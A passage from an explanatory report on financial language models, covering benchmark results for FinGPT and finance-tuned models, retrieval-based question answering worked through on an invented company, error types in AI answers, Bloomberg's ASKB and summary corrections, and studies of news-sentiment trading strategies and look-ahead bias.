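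Independent tests gave FinGPT much worse results. In *FinBen*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on 36 datasets covering 24 financial tasks. The models included FinGPT's 7-billion-parameter sentiment model and FinMA-7B, which a different team had fine-tuned from the same base model, LLaMA, on a wider range of financial tasks.

| Task in FinBen | FinGPT | FinMA-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
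| Sentiment, PhraseBank | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Gold headlines | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Names in credit agreements | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Names, second dataset (FiNER-ORD) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Merger completed or only a rumour | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Questions on earnings reports, ConvFinQA | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

FinGPT scored zero on sentiment, the one task its developers had trained it for. Always answering "neutral" would score about 0.44, and a model making ordinary mistakes would still get some answers right, so the zero almost certainly means that the test program could not parse FinGPT's answers. On one dataset, FinBen measures the size of the error, so FinGPT's 0.00 there would be a perfect result. The zeros are probably formatting failures recorded as scores.

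FinGPT's 0.60 on headlines is no better than the score of a program that answers "no" to all nine questions about every headline, which would get 0.598 with Bloomberg's label counts. Three other models in the same table, LLaMA3-8B, InternLM-7B and Mixtral, also scored exactly 0.60, and all four were probably giving, or getting credit for, one constant answer. FinGPT also has a perfect 1.00 on a card fraud test, but its Matthews correlation coefficient on that test is 0.00, the same as for a program that always gives the same answer.

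FinBen provides almost no evidence of how well FinGPT understands financial text, but it does show that an adapter can fail completely when a user words a request differently from the training examples. A firm that downloads an adapter should first run it with the developers' prompt template and check that it reproduces their scores.

FinMA-7B is a fairer test of fine-tuning. It beat GPT-4 by about ten points on PhraseBank sentiment and on headlines, but scored zero on the second names dataset and 0.14 on telling completed mergers from rumours. Xie and colleagues noted that it did worse than LLaMA2-7B-chat, a general model of the same size, on many other classification tasks. Djagba and Odinakachukwu found that FinGPT's results were similarly uneven.

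GPT-4 scored 0.78 on the PhraseBank in FinBen and 0.86 in the best run by Li and colleagues. The difference comes from the prompt, the examples and the choice of test sentences. Ranking two models using scores from different papers is therefore meaningful only if the gap between them is much larger than 0.08.

### Finance-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved on to fine-tuning reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. The finance versions still score below general-purpose models on most of the recent tests.

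*BizFinBench.v2* (2026), a bilingual benchmark built from real users' data, ranked GPT-5 first with an average accuracy of 61.5%. The best open general model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, reached 53.3%. The best finance-specialised model scored 35.7%, 5.6 points below Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. But two commercial general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, did badly on the tasks that demand exact figures.

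Another benchmark tests whether models can find errors in financial documents. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), two finance reasoning models, Fin-R1 and Dianjin-R1-7B, scored substantially lower than the general models Qwen3-8B (39.99%) and Qwen3-14B (43.15%). The paper concludes that the base model limits what fine-tuning can achieve, and that training on related tasks such as summarising and classification did not help models find errors.

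Both finance models started from the previous generation of Qwen, so the test partly compares an old base model with a new one. The comparison is still fair for a buyer, because specialised models nearly always use an older base than the latest general-purpose models. Their developers need months to collect data, fine-tune and test, and by then the base model often has a successor. FinGPT's own adapters are an extreme case, since most of them use base models from 2023.

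*RealFin* (2026) tested 15 models, and every finance-specific one did very poorly on the complex calculation questions from the Chinese accountancy exam, both in their original form and as revised for the benchmark.

The best recent result for specialisation comes from forecasting. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), finance-tuned models as a group forecast share-price reactions slightly better than general models over one of two periods, though general Qwen models had the highest individual scores. The paper also tests a finance-tuned model alongside its general base, which is close to the comparison Bloomberg lacked. Fino1-14B, a finance-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, did worse than Qwen2.5-14B with all five combinations of input information over the period where the finance group led.

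### Finance agents

The newest benchmarks test whole tasks, in which the model acts as an agent that searches filings, chooses which figures to use and calculates a result over many steps.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known series of tests. The questions cover public filings at the level of an entry-level analyst. In the first results, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 48.3% at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, The Decoder reported. By May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Muse Spark and DeepSeek V4. All of these are general-purpose models. They did best on simple retrieval, which analysts find easy but slow. Vals AI then replaced the test with a harder version, and its *Finance Agent v2* shows Gemini 3.5 Flash ahead in accuracy at a lower cost than the top Claude runs.

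Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests understanding of long credit agreements, the documents closest to risk work. Claude Opus 5 led it in August 2026 with 73.19%, which is well short of reliable. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores no longer improve much. The plateau could mean that the remaining questions are beyond current models or that some reference answers are disputable, and outsiders cannot find out which because the test is private.

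Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 share the name FrontierFinance. The one published in April, *FrontierFinance* (2026), asked for complete financial models, the linked calculations that analysts use to project a company's accounts. Human experts graded the results. Experts who did the same tasks averaged 77.2%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 and 61.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The experts took 18.3 hours per task, and the AI agents took less than one hour. The graders would have started over on one of the experts' financial models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. A reviewer can correct a weak financial model in far less than 18 hours but must first notice that it is weak.

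The August benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance* (2026), has 220 questions from investment research and 11,543 grading criteria. The best open-weight model tested, Kimi K3, scored 46.4%, nearly as much as the best closed models, at less than a quarter of the cost. Kimi K3 was also within two points of the leader on CorpFin. These results weaken one of the main arguments for FinGPT, that a firm wanting to keep its documents in-house needed an open model adapted to finance. Such a firm can now run an open general-purpose model that is close to the best available, although this probably requires much bigger machines than a FinGPT adapter does.

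### When specialised training is worth it

The case for specialised training is strongest for narrow labelling, where the same question comes up millions of times, the labels follow the firm's own definitions, and thousands of correct examples exist. BERT on gold headlines, the CRF on credit agreements and FinMA on sentiment all beat GPT-4 under those conditions. GPT-4 is an old model, and the 2026 benchmarks focus on harder tasks, so it is unclear whether current general-purpose models have caught up on narrow labelling. A firm can find out by testing one on a few hundred of its own labelled examples, alongside the trivial baseline and a small fine-tuned classifier.

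Cost depends on volume. If *S* is the cost of setting up a specialised model, including the labels, and each item costs *g* with a general-purpose model and *c* with the specialised one, the firm breaks even after

*n* = *S* / (*g* − *c*) items

Suppose a firm spends $5,000 on labels and training for its own model, which then costs $0.0002 per headline, while a general-purpose model costs $0.002. At these invented prices, the firm breaks even after about 2.8 million headlines. Labelling the 582,734 news items that the FinGPT team collected would cost about $1,170 with the general-purpose model, less than the $5,000 needed to build a specialised one. A news service that labels 100,000 items a day would break even in four weeks. But if it had to buy new labels and retrain every month, it would spend $5,000 a month to save $5,400, a net gain of only $400.

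Small models are also faster. A classifier processes a headline once and returns a label, while a reasoning model may write several hundred words before answering. That delay can rule out the more accurate model for a firm that trades on news in the seconds after publication. The delay doesn't matter to an analyst who reads a summary an hour later.

Specialised training also made BloombergGPT better at facts that rarely appear in general text, such as ticker symbols. This is a weak reason to train a model, because a table of companies and tickers costs less and is easy to update and correct. A program can likewise look up chief executives' names and last quarter's revenue when someone asks.

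The evidence is against specialised training for answering questions about reports, checking documents for errors and multi-step research. These tasks depend most on the base model's general ability, which fine-tuning on short labelled examples has not improved. Access to the right documents also matters, but models still make errors when they have it. Bloomberg seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since ASKB runs on other developers' models and searches Bloomberg's own data.

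A firm that fine-tunes a model should expect to repeat the work whenever a much better base model appears. It can reuse its labelled examples but not the adapter, so it should spend most of the money on the examples.

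## Answering questions from current news and filings

Even a better base model is trained on text that ends on a certain date, which for BloombergGPT was July 2022. Wu and colleagues asked the model to name the chief executives of five companies and judged all five answers correct, including Greg Becker for Silicon Valley Bank. By the time the paper came out on 30 March 2023, Becker had lost his job and California's banking regulator had closed the bank, on 10 March, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

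Two other answers had similar problems. The model named Lance Uggla for IHS Markit, although S&P Global had absorbed that company in February 2022, five months before the training text ended. It named Rosalind Brewer for Walgreens, and she left about five months after the paper appeared. Wu and colleagues cited another model's outdated answer about Citigroup as a reason to keep models up to date, but they did not mention the same fault in their own list.

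### Why retraining does not keep up

Retraining BloombergGPT on newer text would have left it almost two months out of date on its first day of use, because the final training run alone took 53 days. The FinGPT project suggests weekly fine-tuning, which shortens the delay to a few days. That is still too slow for an analyst who wants to know about results a company published that morning.

Adding new text to the training data also does not remove the old text. Because Becker had run the bank since 2011, FinPile probably contains so many articles naming him as chief executive that a few weeks of news about the failure would not outweigh them. A model trained to predict the next token tends to reproduce the more common version.

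Even a fully up-to-date model would answer without a source, because its parameters do not record which document each piece of information came from. This is also a commercial problem for a data company, because clients pay for different packages of research, and a model trained on all of them cannot limit its answers to the packages a particular client has bought.

### One question, step by step

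Retrieval and database queries give the model new information with each question without changing the model. Suppose that on 4 August 2026 an analyst asks, "What was Merriden's operating margin last quarter, and why did it change?" Merriden Pumps is an invented manufacturer, and operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue.

A program has to prepare the filings before anyone can search them:

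1. It downloads each filing, extracts the text and tables, and records the company, the type of document, the period it covers and the filing date.
2. It cuts the text into passages of, say, 500 tokens. The filings in one widely used test set average 143 pages and 116,715 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), so each would produce about 230 passages.
3. A small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

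The rest happens when the analyst asks the question:

1. A language model turns the question into a search. "Merriden" becomes a company identifier, and "last quarter" becomes the three months to 30 June 2026.
2. The program sets aside passages about other companies and periods.
3. It converts the question into an embedding and compares it with each remaining passage.
4. It puts the ten closest passages into the model's input, with an instruction to answer only from them. That is about 5,000 tokens, or 4% of the filing.
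5. The model picks out the figures and writes a calculation, which ordinary software runs.
6. The model writes the answer and links each figure to its passage.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about margins is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A passage about directors' pay at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.

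Companies reuse much of their wording from one quarterly report to the next, so last year's passage about margins can have a similarity score almost as high as this year's. The program therefore has to filter by period.

The right passage contains this table, to which the last row adds the margins:

| US$ thousands | 3 months to June 2026 | 3 months to June 2025 | 6 months to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
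| Revenue | 212,400 | 198,600 | 418,000 |
| Operating profit | 25,488 | 29,790 | 54,340 |
| Operating margin | 12.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |

Elsewhere in the filing, Merriden's managers attribute the fall to higher steel prices and a $4.1 million charge for closing a factory. The charge accounts for 1.9 of the 3.0 percentage points by which the margin fell ($4.1 million / $212.4 million). A good answer says that the margin fell from 15.0% to 12.0% and gives both causes.

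A database is usually a better source for the figures. The model writes a query, as BloombergGPT did for Apple's share price, and the database returns revenue and operating profit for the right company, period and unit. But data vendors often adjust companies' figures to make them comparable. If the vendor leaves out one-off charges, operating profit becomes 29,588 and the margin becomes 13.9%. The database also has no field for the reason the margin fell, so this question needs both methods.

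### From summaries to ASKB

Bloomberg started with tasks that need no search. According to IT Brew (2025), its first AI product of this kind summarised the earnings-call transcript a user had open, and AI-written answers to research questions came later. In April 2025 Bloomberg launched Document Insights, which lets users question a single document and highlights the relevant passages. That date comes from *Bloomberg's AI is Live. It Just Isn't BloombergGPT*, a blog post by Belitsoft, a software contractor that sells similar systems.

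ASKB, which Bloomberg released as a beta on 23 February 2026, searches the whole Terminal. According to the announcement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), this material includes hundreds of millions of company documents, research from over 800 providers and about 5,000 original Bloomberg stories a day. When an answer involves data analysis, ASKB shows the query code, which the user can run again in Excel or BQuant, Bloomberg's programming environment for analysts. Users can also save a multi-step task, such as preparing for an earnings call, and repeat it for other companies.

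Bloomberg has since connected ASKB to more of its clients' own material. In April it announced links to their portfolios and internal research notes, and to card-spending data and interviews with industry experts. It announced the general release on 15 October in *The Next Evolution of ASKB* (2026), adding links to users' chat conversations, worksheets and files. On 28 October Bloomberg (2026) introduced BQuant Assistant, a conversational tool that helps users write analysis code inside BQuant.

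Wayne Barlow, who heads Terminal products at Bloomberg, told A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap* (2026) that ASKB's automated tasks gather and combine data and that the user makes the decision. That would place ASKB at the finding and summarising levels. But Fortune (2026) described it as writing full research reports, with financial models and the cases for and against buying a share. A reader short of time could easily treat such a report as a recommendation.

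### What became of BloombergGPT

Bloomberg said little in public about BloombergGPT's role after the 2023 paper. In April 2026 Barlow told A-Team Insight that it had been a research model and was "not used at all in any of our products". ASKB uses commercial and open-weight models, along with smaller ones that Bloomberg builds for particular tasks. Anthropic is one of the outside suppliers. Shawn Edwards, the chief technology officer, told Fortune that ASKB sends each query to the cheapest model that can handle the task reliably.

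Barlow's statement contradicts some earlier accounts. Belitsoft quotes a February 2024 review in which Doug Levin, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, described using BloombergGPT on the Terminal. Levin had probably used another Bloomberg feature.

David Rosenberg, one of BloombergGPT's developers, said in a July 2023 podcast, also quoted by Belitsoft, that Bloomberg wanted its own model because it had data it did not want to send to an outside company. He was also cautious about releasing the model to clients because nobody had solved hallucination. Bloomberg evidently now accepts outside models for at least some of its data.

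A firm can build a similar system without ASKB. Third Bridge, which sells the expert interviews, offers them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to data sources, so a firm's own AI agent can search them. The Terminal costs about $30,000 per user a year, but Edwards told Fortune that the few customers who had tried to do the work themselves had found it harder than it looks. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though the Merriden example partly supports him, because someone has to extract the tables correctly, record the periods and keep the index up to date for every company the firm follows.

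### How answers go wrong

The Merriden question could produce at least six kinds of wrong answer, even if the right filing is in the index.

| Error | Faulty answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | "The margin was 13.9%." | The search found a press release that gives the margin before the closure charge. |
| Wrong period | "The margin was 13.0%." | The model read the six-month column. |
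| Wrong unit | "Revenue was $212 billion." | The model read thousands as millions. |
| Arithmetic slip | "The margin fell by 20 points." | It fell by 3 points, which is 20% of the earlier figure. |
| Unsupported claim | "Weak demand reduced the margin." | The filing does not mention weak demand, and revenue rose by 7%. |
| Omission | "Dearer steel reduced the margin." | The answer leaves out the closure charge, which caused nearly two-thirds of the fall. |

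Some of these are hard to notice. The 13.9% figure comes from a real company document, and the sentence about steel is true but incomplete.

A unit error can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the model reads a whole table of thousands as millions, it still calculates the correct margin, because both numbers are wrong by the same factor. The error causes problems when the model combines the table with another document. For example, a press release might give Merriden's net debt as $336 million, while the filing gives its operating profit for the past four quarters as 112,000, in thousands.

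Correct: $336 million / $112 million = 3.0

Misread: $336 million / $112,000 million = 0.003

A bank that reviews every borrower with a ratio above 2.5 would not look at Merriden. An automatic check of revenue per employee would catch the mistake. If Merriden has 2,900 employees and annual revenue of $820 million, its revenue per employee is about $283,000. The misread revenue would give an implausible $283 million.

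### FinanceBench

The best-known early measurement of such errors is *FINANCEBENCH* (2023), by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues. They wrote 10,231 questions about public companies, with answers and supporting evidence, and meant them to be straightforward, as a minimum standard. They tested 16 combinations of model and set-up on 150 of the questions and checked all 2,400 answers by hand.

*FinanceBench* is still in use, and *Bad Genius* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 on it, describes its 150 questions as three groups of 50. One group has questions that require a figure or ratio from the accounts, another has general questions an analyst might ask about any company, and the last has questions an annotator wrote for a particular company.

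GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, performed very differently depending on what it received with the question:

| Material supplied to GPT-4-Turbo | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 9% |
| Passages from a search of all the filings together | 19% |
| Passages from a search of the right filing only | 50% |
| Nearly the whole of the right filing | 79% |

The 9% and 50% scores come from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, and the 79% comes from The Decoder. The failure rate fell from 81% to 21% as the search became easier and then unnecessary, so about three-quarters of the failures in the search of all filings came from not finding the right text. In the last two rows the researchers had already chosen the filing, but a real user's system has to choose it. An analyst comparing ten companies over five years would need 50 annual reports,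 far too many to put into one prompt.

Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 each answered 29 of the 150 questions correctly when searching all the filings, but Llama 2 gave far more wrong answers. GPT-4-Turbo answered 20 questions incorrectly and declined to answer 101, while Llama 2 answered 104 incorrectly and declined 17. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-4-Turbo got 59% right and Llama 2 got 22% right.

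Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to a firm, a refusal is worth nothing and a wrong answer costs *c*. The value of the 150 answers is then:

GPT-4-Turbo: 29 − 20*c*

Llama 2: 29 − 104*c*

GPT-4-Turbo is worth using only if a wrong answer costs less than 1.45 times what a right one brings in. For Llama 2, the limit is 0.28 times. In most financial work a wrong figure costs much more than either limit, so neither system was fit for use without checking.

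*FinanceBench* also barely tests explanations. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) classified the 141 public questions whose source documents were still available. Of these, 53 required only finding a single figure, and only two asked what had caused a change, as the second half of the Merriden question does.

### Tests since 2025

As with the older public datasets, newer models may have memorised the 150 public questions. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) reduces this risk by using documents published in 2024 or later. People with at least two or three years' experience at large investment banks wrote its 537 questions, and a second expert checked each one. Most of the questions require several documents. Vals AI runs the test, and the best model in May 2026 failed more than a third of the questions. FinanceQA, also from 2025, imitates the daily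 work of analysts at financial institutions. Models failed about 60% of its tasks, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026).

*FrontierFinance* (August 2026) reports that current models have largely mastered the simpler task of extracting a figure from a filing. The benchmark was developed at Samaya AI, which sells a research system for investors. That system ranked first with 56.0%, ahead of the best general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5, with 49.2%. The questions and grading code are public, so competitors can check the ranking.

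Each score is the share of a question's criteria that the answer meets, as judged by three AI models. Questions have an average of 52 criteria, such as a figure the answer must include. An answer can therefore lose most of its points by leaving things out, so the scores are not error rates. Samaya's system met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of the questions, such as how many people US Steel employs, 63% on the middle third and 37% on the hardest.

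The search software matters as well as the model. Some models skipped the search and went straight to web addresses they had learned in training, and they hit broken links much more often. Their information about where to find current documents was out of date, like BloombergGPT's list of chief executives.

### Bloomberg's corrections to its news summaries

Errors also occur when the model is given only the right document. In January 2025 Bloomberg News began publishing AI-generated summaries with its articles. On 29 March The New York Times reported that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of them that year, as Roush (2025) noted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. One summary, for a scoop about President Trump's car tariffs, gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs, although the article itself was correct.

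The Washington Times (2025) searched Google and found at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had removed the summary. One summary, of an article about the sale of steel mills, wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed the owner's plans.

Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards and that its journalists could remove a summary before or after publication. Even if the figure is right, 1% is a lot for a large publisher, since 1,000 summaries a day would include ten substandard ones. There may also be errors that nobody noticed.

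Both mistakes are easy to miss without reading the full article, and people read summaries to avoid doing that. A summary of an earnings call can fail in the same way, for example by giving the wrong quarter for a profit forecast.

### Safeguards and the errors they miss

Barlow told A-Team Insight that because ASKB cites its sources, Bloomberg can automatically check whether a number in a summary came from the cited document, down to the individual bullet point. This should catch invented numbers, but it would miss most of the errors in the Merriden table. The six-month operating profit of 54,340 is in the filing, so a wrong answer that uses it would pass. The correct margin of 12.0% might fail, because the filing gives only the two figures the model used to calculate it.

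Citations also leave users to check the answers. According to Belitsoft, when BloombergGPT was new, its developers worried that people might spend as much time checking answers as they saved by asking for them. Links to the exact passage make each check quicker, but users who find no mistakes for a month will probably check less, which makes them more likely to miss the next mistake.

Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software prevents errors such as ChatGPT's faulty addition of three correct figures, but it doesn't fix a calculation that uses the wrong inputs. ASKB shows its query code, so a user who can read it can check which fields and periods went into the result.

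A system that refuses to answer when it finds no evidence gives fewer wrong answers. GPT-4-Turbo did this in 2023, but it declined two-thirds of the questions, and few people would keep using such a tool. Better search reduces both refusals and wrong answers. A refusal rule does not catch answers that leave out something important, because the system has evidence for everything it included.

A report with more figures is more likely to contain an error. If each figure is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about one in three reports with 40 figures would contain at least one wrong figure (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). This matters for ASKB's saved tasks, which can run on a schedule and produce a report for every company in a portfolio.

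Bloomberg relies heavily on its own tests. Edwards told Fortune that experts on bonds, shares and market structure left their usual work to write the tests, and that AI models can grade only the easy cases, leaving the rest to people. Barlow said Bloomberg checks whether each new model meets its internal target and tracks whether clients' complaints concern facts, presentation or relevance. Amanda Stent, also of Bloomberg, told Technology Magazine (2026) that ASKB puts accuracy ahead of speed. Bloomberg publishes accuracy figures for the card-spending data that ASKB uses, but not for ASKB itself. In a poll at Bloomberg's London event in April, half of more than 100 senior people from British financial firms named invented facts and wrong numbers as their main obstacle to using AI.

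Buyers therefore have to test accuracy themselves, on questions their own staff would ask. A bank could start with *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), which provides 999 questions about financial indicators, with correct values, from 209 bank documents. The bank should record correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and note which of the six kinds of error each wrong answer contains. The sample has to be fairly large. If the true error rate were 1%, a run of 300 answers with no errors would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so such a run is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A run of 30 with no errors shows only that the rate is probably below 10%. Buyers also have to repeat the test when the supplier changes the underlying models, which the supplier may do without telling them.

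## Forecasting prices and trading

An analyst can check an answer about a filing against the filing itself, but has no document to check a share price forecast against. A forecast is also worth money only if other traders have not already acted on the same news. Most research on trading with language models tests a strategy in which a model scores each day's news and a trader buys or sells shares according to the scores.

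### From a headline to a trade

A simple version works like this:

1. A program collects the headlines published since the market closed and matches each one to a company.
2. The model scores each headline, for example 1 for good news, 0 for unclear news and −1 for bad news.
3. The program averages the scores for each company and ranks the companies.
4. When the market opens, the program buys the shares with the best scores and sells short the shares with the worst.
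5. At the close it ends every position, and the next morning it starts again. Traders call this change of holdings rebalancing.

The table shows one invented day.

| Company | Headline scores | Average | Position | Share price, open to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1 | Buy | +0.9% |
| B | 1, 0 | 0.5 | Buy | −0.3% |
| C | 0 | 0 | None | +1.2% |
| D | 0, −1 | −0.5 | Short | +0.2% |
| E | −1 | −1 | Short | −0.6% |

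The two shares the program bought rose 0.3% on average. The two it sold short fell 0.2% on average, which is a gain for a short seller, so the day's profit was 0.5% of the amount placed on each side. If the whole market had risen by another 1%, the bought shares would have gained 1% more and the short positions would have lost 1% more, leaving the same profit. Researchers like this design because it tests whether the model can tell good shares from bad ones, whatever the market does.

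Trading studies usually report the result as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash divided by the standard deviation of the returns, scaled to a year. The American stock market's ratio has been roughly 0.4 to 0.5 over the long run.

### GPT-4 and 159,137 headlines

The best-known study of this strategy is Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). Its latest version, from October 2025, covers 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies between October 2021 and May 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They used a version of GPT-4 whose training text ended in September 2021, before the first headline.

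A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a large share buyback. A data vendor's sentiment program scored this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad news, because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

In the study, shares with good overnight news beat those with bad news by an average of 3.06% a day between the previous close and the next open, and did so on 93% of days. A trader could have earned this only by knowing the news before its publication. Between the open and the close, when anyone could trade, the study's trading strategy earned 0.34% a day and made money on 58% of days, for a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. About nine-tenths of the total gain therefore came before the market opened.

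The remaining tenth came mostly from places where trading is difficult:

- The short positions earned 0.26% a day and the bought shares only 0.08%.
- Among the smallest companies, shares with good scores beat shares with bad scores by about 0.98 percentage points over the day. Among the rest, the gap was about 0.17 points.
- Prices kept moving after news of share dealings by company insiders, dividends and appearances at healthcare conferences. After earnings reports, which professional investors watch closely, GPT-4's scores predicted no further movement.

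Larger models generally did better. GPT-3.5 reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, while several small models from 2018 and 2019 lost money. A version of FinBERT, the only finance-specialised model among the twelve tested, also lost money, with a ratio of −0.33. But it labelled three-quarters of the headlines neutral, so its portfolios were much smaller and the comparison is rough.

### Trading costs

An investor who only buys shares, as most private investors do, would have earned the 0.08% a day from the bought side. That looks attractive over a year of 252 trading days:

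0.08% × 252 ≈ 20%

But the strategy replaces its whole portfolio every day. If selling the old shares costs 0.05% and buying the new ones costs another 0.05%, the result changes sign:

0.08% − (0.05% + 0.05%) = −0.02% a day, or about −5% a year

The investor breaks even only if each side costs 0.04% or less. More generally:

net daily return = gross daily return − turnover × cost of a round trip

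Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the program replaces each day, and a round trip is one purchase and one sale. Lopez-Lira and Tang report a turnover of about 190% a day for the full strategy, which both buys and sells short. The table applies the formula to their 0.34% and shows the results alongside the total returns they published.

| Cost of a round trip | Net daily return | Published total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
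|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34% | about 700% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% | over 300% |
| 0.10% | 0.15% | over 100% |
| 0.20% | −0.04% | none; the strategy loses its profit |

The full strategy therefore breaks even at a round-trip cost of about 0.18%. Shares in large American companies often cost less than that to trade, but the profit came mainly from shorting and from small companies, whose shares cost more. The cost figures represent commissions and price impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price. A short seller must also pay to borrow the shares. The short side held about 20 companies on an average day, so a fund with $100 million on that side would have to sell about $5 million of each at the open and buy it all back by the close. For many small companies, that would move the price by far more than 0.18%.

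Trading less often helps only slightly. When Lopez-Lira and Tang replaced a quarter of the portfolio each day instead of all of it, the Sharpe ratio at a round-trip cost of 0.10% rose from 1.29 to 1.34.

### Has the signal lasted?

The strategy's Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors were adopting language models and trading on the same news faster, and that changing market conditions may also have contributed.

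The decline is probably real, but the individual figures are uncertain. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√*T*, where *T* is the length of the test in years. It is about 2 for a single quarter and about 1.6 for five months, so the 1.22 for 2024 is compatible with both no profit and the average for the whole period. The timing also does not fit the explanation perfectly, because most of the fall from 6.54 to 3.68 had already happened when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

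A similar decline appears in models that forecast from past prices alone. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) retrained one such model, TimesFM, every week and found that its Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025.

The most careful recent test found no usable signal in large companies. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (*Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, 2026) had models read news about S&P 500 companies up to 9.15 each morning, 15 minutes before the New York market opens. They chose their models and settings on data from 2025, fixed the analysis in advance, and then looked at the results for January to July 2026 once.

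Their measure is the information coefficient, the correlation between the model's ranking of the day's companies and the ranking of their actual price moves, after removing market and sector effects. A perfect ranking scores 1 and one with no predictive value scores 0. Even 0.05 can be profitable if it holds across hundreds of shares every day. Three commercial models scored between 0.074 and 0.077 for the move from the previous close to the open, and between −0.001 and 0.002 for the move from the open to the close.

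Even the first of these figures overstates the models' performance, because premarket trading starts at 4 a.m. and part of the price move had already happened when the models received the news. The scores were highest for news that arrived after 8 a.m.

The team also fine-tuned an open model on news and returns from 2024 and 2025, much as FinGPT's developers did with price labels. Its coefficient for the whole day's move was 0.055 and 0.065 in the two quarters used to choose the model, but 0.020 in the 2026 test. Using its scores to buy and short stocks at the open gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 before costs and −6.03 after costs of 0.10% a side. The strategy needed costs below 0.005% a side to break even.

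This test lasted seven months and covered only the largest American companies, where Lopez-Lira and Tang also found little price movement left after the market opened. Several of the authors work for trading-technology firms, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

Two other studies are more favourable. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, started with 3.1 million news items, kept 973,481 about 3,452 American companies, and tested the models only on news published after the release of LLaMA-3, the strongest of them. The LLaMA-3 strategy had the best Sharpe ratio after costs of 0.05% and stayed profitable under stricter assumptions, with its gains concentrated in articles with complicated wording. The sample is much wider than the S&P 500, which may explain the difference. It also includes shares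 with a spread (the gap between the buying and selling price) of up to 20%. A trader who buys and sells a share with a 1% spread loses about 1%, many times the assumed cost. Kirtac does limit how much the strategy may trade in each share.

Anic, Barbon and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to adjust a momentum strategy, which buys shares that have recently risen. The model judged whether the latest news supported a further rise, and the program changed its holdings to match. This improved on ordinary momentum in S&P 500 shares after costs, including in the period after the model's training data ended. The model has less to do in this approach because the momentum strategy has already picked the shares.

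Researchers can also misread the price movement that follows news. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) measured when prices absorb news and used placebo comparisons to show that taking the later drift at face value would mislead anyone using this kind of strategy.

### Look-ahead bias in language models

In an ordinary backtest, look-ahead bias comes from the data, for example when a program uses accounts that a company had not yet published. A language model can introduce the same bias through its parameters, even if every input is correctly dated. A model trained on text from 2022 has probably processed articles about which shares rose in 2021 and why. A backtest of BloombergGPT on news from 2015 would have this flaw because the model's training text runs to 2022.

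Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o could reproduce from memory the exact level of the S&P 500 on some past dates and unemployment rates to a tenth of a point. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. Growth exceeded that rate in about half of quarters. GPT-4o was right on 97.6% of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after, because an instruction in the prompt does not remove information from the parameters. On quarters after its real training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time, worse than chance.

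Their main argument is that a correct "forecast" of growth in 2019 cannot show whether a model has forecasting skill or has memorised the figure. A wrong answer doesn't settle the question either, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who does not know the outcome. Nor does adding a few later dates as a check, because chance can hide the difference in a small sample.

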